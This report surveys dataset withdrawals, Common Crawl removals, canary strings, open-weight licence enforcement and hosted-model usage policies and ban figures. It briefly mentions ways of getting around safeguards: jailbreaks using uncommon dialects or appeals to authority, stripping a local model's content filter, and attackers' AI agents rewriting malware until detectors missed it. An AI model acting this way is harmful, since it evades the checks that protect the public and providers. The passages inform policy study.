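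Withdrawing a dataset can also create a norm against using it, but the creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did not make clear that researchers should stop. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because the research challenge was over. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research-ethics rules, but not through an official channel. The official copy of MS-Celeb-1M's licence, which prohibited redistribution, went offline with the website. People who found the images later might not have seen the original terms or any warning against using the data.

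Later withdrawals have run into the same problem, including LAION's withdrawal of LAION-5B in 2023. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, forced the withdrawal of Books3 that year, but this did not change models already trained on the books.

### Asking Common Crawl to delete pages

Common Crawl's archive is the source of more than 50 training datasets, including C4. A robots.txt rule doesn't affect pages that Common Crawl has already collected, so several publishers have asked it to delete them.

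In July 2023, The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its content, and the Danish Rights Alliance began asking a year later. Common Crawl's lawyer told the Alliance in December 2024 that about 50% of its members' content had been removed. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive still held large quantities of articles from the Times and the Alliance's members. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises the investigation. Reisner found no sign that anyone had modified the archive's content files since 2016. Common Crawl's search tool showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. More than 1,000 other domains produced the same false result for several crawls. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded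 that its articles were gone.

Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading anyone. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) said that editing the archive's files after publication would break their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public tools. He also said that nobody there had claimed the removal work was complete, and that the search tool was never meant to confirm removals.

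Skrenta's reply supports Reisner's main finding, since hiding an address in a search tool leaves the article in the files, which developers can download directly. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the lawyer's 50% figure. If Common Crawl can't delete anything from its files, the figure may refer to hidden addresses, but Skrenta didn't tell Reisner where it came from. Common Crawl could presumably replace old files with new versions that omit the articles, but that would mean reprocessing an enormous archive, and it wouldn't affect the copies in C4 and other derived datasets.

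Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a legal demand to stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had. Common Crawl publishes a list of site owners who have opted out, with one entry covering more than 900 news websites. Developers could use the list to filter older crawls, but they don't have to.

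Stefan Baack, a former Mozilla researcher, suggested that Common Crawl require attribution from everyone who uses its data, which would help publishers trace their articles. Skrenta told Reisner that he had no plans to do this. "We can't police that whole thing," he said.

### Canary strings

People who write tests for AI models also ask dataset builders to leave the test questions out of training data. A model that has already seen the questions can score well by remembering the answers. Some test makers put a canary string in every file to make the questions easy to filter out. This is a long random code, usually with a note asking developers not to train on any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, has one.

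The code can also reveal a breach. Nobody could guess it, so a model that completes it from the first few characters has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. But that document may have been a forum post about the code, so the result doesn't prove that the model saw the questions. A model that can't complete the code may still have trained on the questions, because anyone who copies them into a new dataset can leave out the code, just as people leave out licences.

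Developers have their own reason to respect canary strings, since they learn little about a model's abilities from a test it has memorised. But the filtering can fail. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had inadvertently got into the training data, and it left BIG-bench out of the reported results.

### Ignorance or deliberate violation?

The audits show that licence terms disappear, but they can't distinguish between the possible reasons. A developer who puts an Apache label on a model trained on non-commercial data may have copied a wrong label from Hugging Face, read the correct licence and decided that it didn't apply to models, or known that it applied and ignored it.

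Ignorance plausibly explains many cases, since the labels are so often missing. People who do read a licence may still be unsure what it permits. *LicenseGPT*, a paper about software for interpreting dataset licences, says that even specialist lawyers find this difficult to work out.

Some evidence suggests that people knowingly take the risk. Peng and colleagues found 14 online posts asking whether developers could use models trained on non-commercial data. One person replied that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did." Another said that many developers sell models trained on ImageNet without caring about the law, and that this is hard to prove. These replies show that some developers knew about the issue, but Peng and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't establish how common the attitude is.

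False statements about where data came from are more suspicious. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes medical papers that relied on datasets of unknown origin. Barnett, a researcher quoted in the article, said most of the authors were "clearly lying" because they gave different sources for the same dataset. These statements concern the data's origin rather than its licence, and some authors may have repeated a false description they found elsewhere.

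A direct request is the clearest evidence that someone knew about a restriction. After July 2023, Common Crawl can't claim that it didn't know what the New York Times wanted, though that doesn't settle whether keeping the articles was unlawful. A developer who downloads a mislabelled dataset usually gets no such request, so proving a deliberate violation would probably require internal messages or records showing that someone had read the licence.

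## What do open-weight licences forbid, and do users comply?

Some open-weight licences require little more than keeping a copyright notice. Others ban a long list of uses, exclude a whole region, or require the largest companies to negotiate separate terms. Developers who build on these models usually leave out the original notices and terms, though this isn't always a breach. Nobody knows how often people break the bans on harmful uses, because a company can't see what others do with weights it has released.

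### What the licences say

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, forbid no uses. Google wrote its own terms for earlier models in its open Gemma family, but the newest generation uses Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says this is partly because developers already understand that licence. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) centre on a list of forbidden uses. One of them, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M, came with Stable Diffusion.

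| Licence | Forbidden uses | Size threshold | Credit | Regional limit | Duties when passing the model on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | None | None | Keep copyright notices | None | Include the licence text; Apache also requires a note in changed files |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Listed in a separate policy | 700 million monthly users | Display "Built with Llama"; begin a new model's name with "Llama" | No rights in multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | Include the licence and a notice file |
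| Earlier Gemma terms (Google) | Listed in a separate policy, which Google can update | None | Include a notice file | None | Bind recipients to the same use restrictions |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Listed in the licence | None | Keep copyright notices | None | Bind recipients to the same use restrictions |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | None | 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Above the threshold, display "Kimi K2.5" | None | Include the licence text |

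The lists of forbidden uses overlap but differ in detail. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans spam, fake reviews, impersonation, passing off the model's output as human work, and hiding a system's known dangers from its users. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), the RAIL licence bans medical advice outright, whereas Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned only the unauthorised or unlicensed practice of medicine and other professions. A licensed doctor who used a model to advise patients could therefore break the RAIL licence but comply with Meta's Llama 2 policy.

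Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* ban the uses listed in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which reserves Google's right to update the list. A use that was permitted when someone downloaded the model could later become a breach, although a court might not hold people to a change they never saw.

Meta measures a company's size once, before a model's release, while Moonshot's threshold can apply at any time. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company that had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before the release must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse. The 700 million threshold dates from Llama 2 in July 2023, when Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. A start-up that had five million users in March 2025, the month before Llama 4 came out, could reach 800 million in 2027 and still not need Meta's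 permission to use the model. Under Moonshot's licence, the same start-up would have to display "Kimi K2.5" as soon as a commercial product using that model passed 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Moonshot has since tightened its terms. The licence for its earlier Kimi K2 was the MIT licence plus one paragraph about displaying the name. The licence for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, adds a rule for "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell access to models running on their own servers. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that such a business must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. A large cloud company that hosts K3 for a few customers would therefore need an agreement. According to Interconnected,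 companies that only use K3 internally should still be able to do so for free.

Under its regional limit, the bluntest of these clauses, Meta grants no rights in its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies with their main office there. Both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. The policy exempts people who use a product someone else has built on the models. A Paris newspaper could therefore subscribe to an American company's Llama 4 service but couldn't run Llama 4 on its own computers.

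Licences that restrict what people may use a model for don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, the usual standard for software. Meta advertised Llama 2 as open source anyway. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently describes K3 as "open weight".

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, cut off their access or get the copies back. Meta had this problem in 2023, when its first LLaMA model leaked from a release meant for researchers. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites with unofficial copies, but Henderson and Lemley report that it eventually gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

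Some users never see the terms. Meta and Stability AI ask people to accept a licence before downloading a model from the official page, but others re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a third-party website that offered Stable Diffusion without displaying any terms.

Lawmakers have sometimes overlooked the limits of licence enforcement. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires some developers to put a hidden marker in AI-generated content so that others can identify it. Developers must also require their licensees, by contract, to keep this feature. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The developer can enforce this by cutting off access if it hosts the model. Revoking the licence does not disable weights that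 the licensee has already downloaded, so the model keeps working until the licensee chooses to stop or a court intervenes.

### Does anyone own the weights?

If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and a copyright licence loses its main means of enforcement. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think US law probably gives no one such a copyright. They cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and European law.

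Henderson and Lemley's argument starts with authorship, because American copyright protects only what people create. In 2023, the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a human. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to writing a prompt for an image generator, which the Office usually doesn't consider enough to make someone the author of the image. Copyright also excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input into an output.

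Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which courts protect by copyright even though nobody writes it by hand either. They argue that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, while weights have no such original. The training data isn't such an original, because developers mostly collect it from other people. Gathering everything available on the web also involves too little creative selection to earn a copyright in the collection, and the United States has no equivalent of the EU's database right.

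A developer could still argue that its model has memorised some text the developer owns, and that copying the weights therefore copies the text. That argument would be awkward for a company that is telling other courts that its models don't store the books and articles they learned from. Copyright may well protect the program that runs the weights, but users can usually replace that program with another.

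Without copyright, a developer must rely mainly on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a student accepts Meta's licence, fine-tunes a Llama model and posts the result without any terms. A marketing company then downloads it and uses it to write fake reviews. The student may have breached the licence by leaving out the terms, but Meta would have no contract claim against the marketing company, which never agreed to anything with Meta.

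Even the claim against the student could fail if copyright law pre-empts it, as it did X Corp.'s claims over scraped posts. American courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, the Seventh Circuit held that copyright law usually doesn't pre-empt an ordinary contract between two parties. In 2022, the Second Circuit ruled against Genius, a website where music fans transcribe lyrics. Genius had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, but it didn't own the lyrics, and the court decided that its contract claim was really a copyright claim.

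Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to be easier to enforce than restrictions on copying, because the bans concern what people do with a model and often protect the public. But a developer may have trouble proving that it lost anything. If someone uses Llama to harass a neighbour, most of the harm falls on the neighbour rather than on Meta.

Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks don't help much either. Someone who removes the content filter from a model on their own computer already has lawful access to the model, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that these laws apply.

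### What supporters of the licences can reply

The leading precedent for licensors is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen's project gave its code away under a licence that required anyone who distributed it to credit the authors and describe any changes. A competitor put some of the files into a commercial product and did neither. The trial court treated these requirements as promises, so Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract. The appeal court instead treated them as conditions on the permission to copy. Anyone who ignores such a condition is copying without permission, which infringes copyright even if the software is free.

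*Jacobsen* shows that a free software licence can be legally enforceable. It doesn't rebut Henderson and Lemley, because people wrote Jacobsen's code, so the court didn't have to decide whether the output of an automated process can be copyrighted.

A developer that did own a copyright in its weights would still have to show that the broken clause was a condition of the licence. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Blizzard's ban on using bots to play *World of Warcraft* failed this test. A duty to include the licence text with every copy of a model would probably pass, since it governs distribution, but a ban on harassing people probably wouldn't. The RAIL licence also words its bans as things the user agrees not to do, which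 sounds more like a promise than a condition. The clauses that matter most for safety may therefore be the hardest to enforce through copyright.

Jewitt and colleagues are more confident about the law in their February 2026 audit, *Permissive-Washing*. They argue that a model works as a component of an application, like any other software, and that courts already enforce open-source software licences. Besides *Jacobsen*, they cite a 2024 decision in which a Paris appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaking an open-source licence. Both cases concerned code that people had written. Treating weights as ordinary software assumes that copyright covers them, which is disputed.

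No court appears to have settled whether developers can enforce these licences' restrictions on harmful use. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to do so, even though people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. Developers have a reason to avoid such a case, because many train on web pages whose owners prohibit scraping, and a ruling that strengthened one-sided terms could help those owners sue them.

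Public authorities can act without relying on the licence. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the operators of websites that made non-consensual sexual images with modified open models. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach because they think legislators rather than companies should decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

### How often terms disappear

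Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tested whether licence terms survive when developers build applications on open models. They selected 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and looked for them in public code on GitHub:

1. They searched GitHub's Python files for each model's full name.
2. They checked that the program really loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. To do this they compared the code with about 11,000 known ways of running a model.
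3. They scanned each application's files to find its licences.
4. They compared the licences of the model and the application, using a table that shows which ones conflict.

Of 362,424 links between a model and an application where both had a recognisable licence, 35.5% had conflicting licences. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as RAIL or Llama, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that kind.

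The 35.5% figure depends on how the researchers defined a conflict. They reasoned that AI-specific licences require an application to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. When they applied the table behind the European Commission's licensing tool, which doesn't account for such terms, the conflict rate was 3.2%.

The stricter definition better reflects what the AI-specific licences say, but it may count some developers who did nothing wrong. A typical application has a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs the program, so it doesn't contain the model itself. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, and most language models are far larger. If users get the weights from the original page, they can read the licence there, and the developer may not have distributed anything that triggers the duty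 to pass the licence on. An MIT label on such an application could describe only the developer's own code.

Many of the conflicts would be easy to fix. For 86.4% of them, the researchers' software could find a different licence for the application that would satisfy the model's terms. Carelessness is therefore a plausible explanation, since complying would often have taken the developer little effort. Conflicts are harder to fix when a commercial product uses a non-commercial model, because changing the product's licence does not make that use permissible.

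*Permissive-Washing*, by Jewitt and colleagues, found that people who publish models under permissive licences often make compliance difficult by leaving out the terms. Of 4,077 models with a permissive label, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Prominent organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 such organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both.

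By contrast, 74.2% of the permissively licensed applications on GitHub had both. The researchers suggest that the two sites encourage different habits. GitHub users expect a licence file, while Hugging Face displays a label from the model's description page, so publishers can easily forget that the label isn't the licence.

Developers can find the text of the MIT licence elsewhere, but not a copyright notice that the publisher never wrote, so Jewitt and colleagues looked separately at models that had complete paperwork. Applications reproduced the model's copyright notice in 121 of the 2,104 cases where they used one of these models, or 5.75%. This figure has the same weakness as the 2025 result, since an application that only downloads a model may not need to reproduce its notice. The search also counted only exact wording, as it did for the dataset notices.

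Both studies found more licence problems between models and applications than between datasets and models. In the 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in 17.5% of the links between datasets and models, about half the rate between models and applications. *Permissive-Washing* found that models kept a dataset's copyright notice in 28% of cases, and applications kept a model's in 5.75%. However, *Don't Trust the Label*, the group's audit discussed in the section on datasets, found more problems between datasets and models.

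Automated tracing also misses a lot of use. The 2025 search covered only public Python files that gave a model's full name. Including notebooks, a file format popular with data scientists, would have added about 28% more applications to the initial search for the 2026 audit. A company that renames a model and runs it on private servers leaves nothing on GitHub for researchers to find. On Hugging Face, only 29.6% of models name another model as their base. The rest include models trained from scratch, as well as copies whose makers didn't name the original.

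None of these studies measured whether people obey the bans on harmful uses. Whether an application includes the required notices doesn't show whether it is used for something harmful, such as harassment.

### Llama in a Chinese military project

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. In a paper published that June, they described fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to create ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. Reuters couldn't confirm how capable ChatBIT was. The researchers had trained it on 100,000 military dialogue records, a small number for a language model.

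Meta's use policy prohibited military applications and espionage. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke this policy. It also said that one outdated model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI.

Reuters could report the breach because the researchers had published a paper on their work. Meta had no server logs to check, and a laboratory that kept its work secret would probably have escaped notice. Meta also had no practical remedy. It couldn't close an account or disable the model. If it sued, it would have had to show that the researchers had agreed to the licence or infringed a copyright, and then enforce the judgment against part of the Chinese military.

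Within days of the report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, including for military purposes. Meta could waive its own licence terms, but the exception made the ban look more like a choice about which armed forces to help than a principle about military AI.

### Cursor's undisclosed Kimi model

Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from another company's model. A developer then found evidence that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026).

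The evidence that Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was an internal model name that contained "kimi-k2p5". Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* recounts that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, said his team had also tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model, and found it identical to Kimi's. Together with the name, the matching tokenizer was strong evidence but not proof that Cursor had used Kimi's weights, because developers can copy a tokenizer on its own. Du publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees.

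Cursor confirmed the connection within days. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor still had to give credit after this extra training, because the display clause, as quoted in cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, covers derivative works as well as the original. Cursor's revenue was about eight times the threshold, according to WhyOps, but its interface showed only the name "Composer 2".

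Even so, Cursor may not have broken its agreement. The accusations from Moonshot's staff disappeared, and Moonshot posted that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted by deepakness in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*). A licensor can give a customer different terms from the public ones, and if this deal waived the display clause, Cursor didn't have to show the name. Judging by his question, Du probably didn't know about the partnership, so even a senior employee of the licensor couldn't tell a breach from an authorised use by looking at the product.

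The dispute ended without a lawsuit after Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that it was "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Cursor had reasons to respond that the PLA researchers didn't have. It sells to programmers, some of whom care about crediting other people's work, and it may want to use Moonshot's future models. Cursor was also easier to catch, because anyone could examine how Composer 2 behaved, whereas outsiders knew ChatBIT only from a paper.

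The K3 licence, released four months later, relies less on such detective work. Hosting companies have to advertise the models they sell, so Moonshot can see from their price lists who offers K3. When Willison wrote about the release, seven providers were selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. According to Interconnected, Moonshot probably receives a share of the revenue from its agreements with such companies. But price lists don't show who downloads K3 and runs it privately, and Moonshot is no better able to see what those users do with it than Meta was with ChatBIT.

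## What do acceptable-use policies achieve for hosted models?

Providers of hosted models can refuse requests and close accounts, and they often do both. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Bans stop some misuse, but people can return with another account, and many rules concern what customers do after the conversation ends. The published figures also don't measure how often customers break the rules.

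### From a written rule to a ban

Customers accept a provider's acceptable-use policy as part of the terms of service, and the provider builds some of the rules into the service itself. If someone asks for help writing ransomware, the policy can take effect at several points:

1. The written rule forbids malware, which may be enough for a customer with a legal department.
2. The model refuses, because its developer trained it to decline such requests.
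3. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags the conversation or blocks the answer.
4. An employee reads the flagged conversation and decides whether it broke the policy.
5. The provider warns the customer or limits their use.
6. The provider closes the account, and the customer can appeal.

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are versions of its model, Claude, and several can monitor one conversation for different harms. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also mentions user reports and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account.

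Anthropic acknowledges in its *Usage Policy* that a block doesn't prove the customer did anything wrong. A pharmacist who asks about fatal doses might trigger a filter without breaking any rule. People can also get around the restrictions without being blocked. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, cites research in which people got forbidden answers by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority.

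The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that developers needed advance approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until that November, when OpenAI switched to monitoring. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required advance approval for national security and police uses, and for companies that give others direct access to its models.

### Rules that depend on the customer's word

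A provider sees what happens in a conversation but usually not what happens next. Some rules are therefore much easier to enforce than others:

| Rule | Example of a company that has it | What the provider can see | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't upload child sexual abuse images | Anthropic | The file | Very little, if the image is already known |
| Don't attack computer systems without permission | Anthropic | The request and the code | Whether the system's owner agreed to a test |
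| Don't use the model for academic dishonesty | OpenAI | A request for an essay | Whether a student hands it in |
| Have a qualified person review medical advice | Anthropic | The advice | Whether anyone reviewed it before the patient saw it |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI | Anthropic | The chatbot's replies | What the customer's website or app displays |
| Don't deceive people by claiming that a human alone made AI content | Google | A request for the content | Whose name the customer put on it |

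The last rule comes from Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). A classifier can't do much to enforce it, because a request for a restaurant review looks the same whether the customer plans to label the result as AI-written or sign it with an invented name. Refusing all such requests would also block honest customers.

Users can break a hosted model's usage policy through what they do outside the conversation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an influence campaign that OpenAI shut down. Accounts probably run from China asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, but the operators broke the rules by posting the material on X under fake American identities. They also uploaded work reports that described their aims and their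 methods for avoiding detection on social media. OpenAI would have had much less evidence if they had been more discreet.

Rules that rest on the customer's word can still influence behaviour. Klyman expects companies to follow such rules because their lawyers avoid risk, but doubts that the rules change what the average individual does. A hospital that skips Anthropic's required review could lose access to Claude, and the broken promise might count against it if a patient sued. Someone who uses a free Claude account to write and post fake reviews risks much less.

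### Where the policies agree and differ

Klyman surveyed the policies of 30 developers in April 2024, covering both hosted and open-weight models. He found 127 distinct uses that at least one policy prohibited. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them, the most of any developer, and OpenAI's named 46. The Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, named six.

The most common explicit bans were on misinformation and harassment, each in 26 policies. Only 21 explicitly banned child sexual abuse material or other harm to children, but all 30 banned illegal content, so the other nine developers did not necessarily allow it. The number of items in a policy is therefore a poor measure of how strict it is. Developers of open-weight models even had longer lists on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 items against 20), perhaps because developers lose little by adding a ban that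 nobody can enforce.

Klyman also measured agreement between pairs of policies as the share of the 127 uses that both named or both left out. Anthropic's policy agreed with those of Cohere, Meta, Mistral and several others on less than 60% of the uses. This is awkward for Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to models from all of these developers and would have to enforce a different policy for each. But two short lists score high on this measure even if they have no uses in common. The Technology Innovation Institute named six uses and Together, another developer, named seven, so they could disagree on at most 13 and their score had to be about 90% or higher.

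The current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree about the most serious harms. All three forbid child sexual abuse material, terrorism, fraud, malware, harassment, the promotion of self-harm and sexual images of people who haven't consented. They differ more on the following:

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content about consenting adults | No general ban | Forbids it, including erotic chat | Forbids pornography |
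| Political campaigning | Forbids it, along with lobbying | Forbids deception, such as fake statements by candidates | Forbids deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes |
| Weapons | Forbids developing, buying or using them | Forbids designing or developing them | Doesn't name them, but forbids help with violence and illegal goods |
| Important decisions about people, such as hiring | Requires human review | Requires review by a qualified person, and telling the person affected | Requires human supervision if the decision could harm someone's rights |
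| Real-money gambling | Forbids it | Doesn't mention it | Doesn't mention it |

The wording can matter a great deal to a customer. Under OpenAI's rule, a candidate for mayor can't use ChatGPT to help with an honest leaflet, but can use Claude under Anthropic's. In 2024 Klyman listed Anthropic among nine developers that explicitly restricted political content. Its current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, targets deception instead. Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions entirely in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full.

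The companies grant exceptions in different ways. OpenAI approves particular partners case by case, sometimes with written terms, and only for the agreed use. Anthropic lets security professionals and life scientists apply for looser safeguards, and checks who the applicants are. It can also negotiate different limits with government customers. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's clause is the broadest, but its policy describes no way to apply, so a film-maker may not find out whether an exception covers a violent scene until the model refuses or Google sends a notice.

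### What the providers have reported

Anthropic publishes a total for banned accounts every six months, starting with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025):

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

The total rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. This could reflect more customers, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups, but Anthropic's figures don't separate these causes. The figures also cover more than harmful use. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and of its rules about which countries it serves. *Safeguards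 warnings and appeals* lists signing up from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, so some of the 11.4 million may have been banned only for their location.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic makes mistakes. It reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months it had reversed 1,700 bans from 52,000 appeals, about 3%, according to Anthropic figures quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts. The reversals come to less than 0.4% of all bans in 2026. Neither that figure nor the share of successful appeals is the error rate, because most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have had a good case but moved to another company's chatbot.

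The other large providers report less about bans. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no overall total of bans, but it reports 126,597 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period. OpenAI has far more users, so the difference doesn't show that its service attracts more abuse per user. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. According to Klyman, Google told researchers in 2024 that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

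EU law requires some further statistics, but these are hard to compare. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions and that OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension. Anthropic's EU report covers only some features of Claude.ai.

### Kinds of misuse

The companies also publish threat reports, which describe selected cases in detail. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began reporting, and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The networks were involved in scams, hacking, covert influence campaigns and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations.

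Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and adds biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, but by then the group had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data.

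Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so hackers who asked a few questions and left are probably under-represented. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher grew from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

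Providers often need outside help to find misuse. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different companies' models for different stages of their work. Each provider then sees only part of the plan, and that part may look harmless.

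The most serious known failure of a ban happened in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for links to violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but didn't tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan. The account's owner evaded the ban by opening a second account, and on 10 February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports. OpenAI discovered the second account only after police released the killer's name.

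OpenAI's vice-president for global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that, under its newer rules, the company would have referred the first account to the police (O'Leary, 2026). She also promised better detection of people who return after a ban. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Every enforcement step up to the ban had worked as designed, but the ban did not keep this person off ChatGPT.

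### Why bans per account is not a violation rate

Dividing the number of bans by the number of accounts seems an obvious way to estimate how many customers break the rules. An invented service with 100,000 accounts shows the problem. Suppose the provider bans 300 of them in a month, or 0.3%:

- 200 signed up from a country that the provider doesn't serve.
- 40 belong to a single spammer.
- 10 are mistakes.
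- 50 belong to 50 different people who asked for something harmful.

The 300 bans therefore involve only 51 people who misused the model. The figure also leaves out anyone who broke a rule without the provider noticing and anyone who got only a warning. If the provider improves its classifiers, bans will go up even if customers behave as before.

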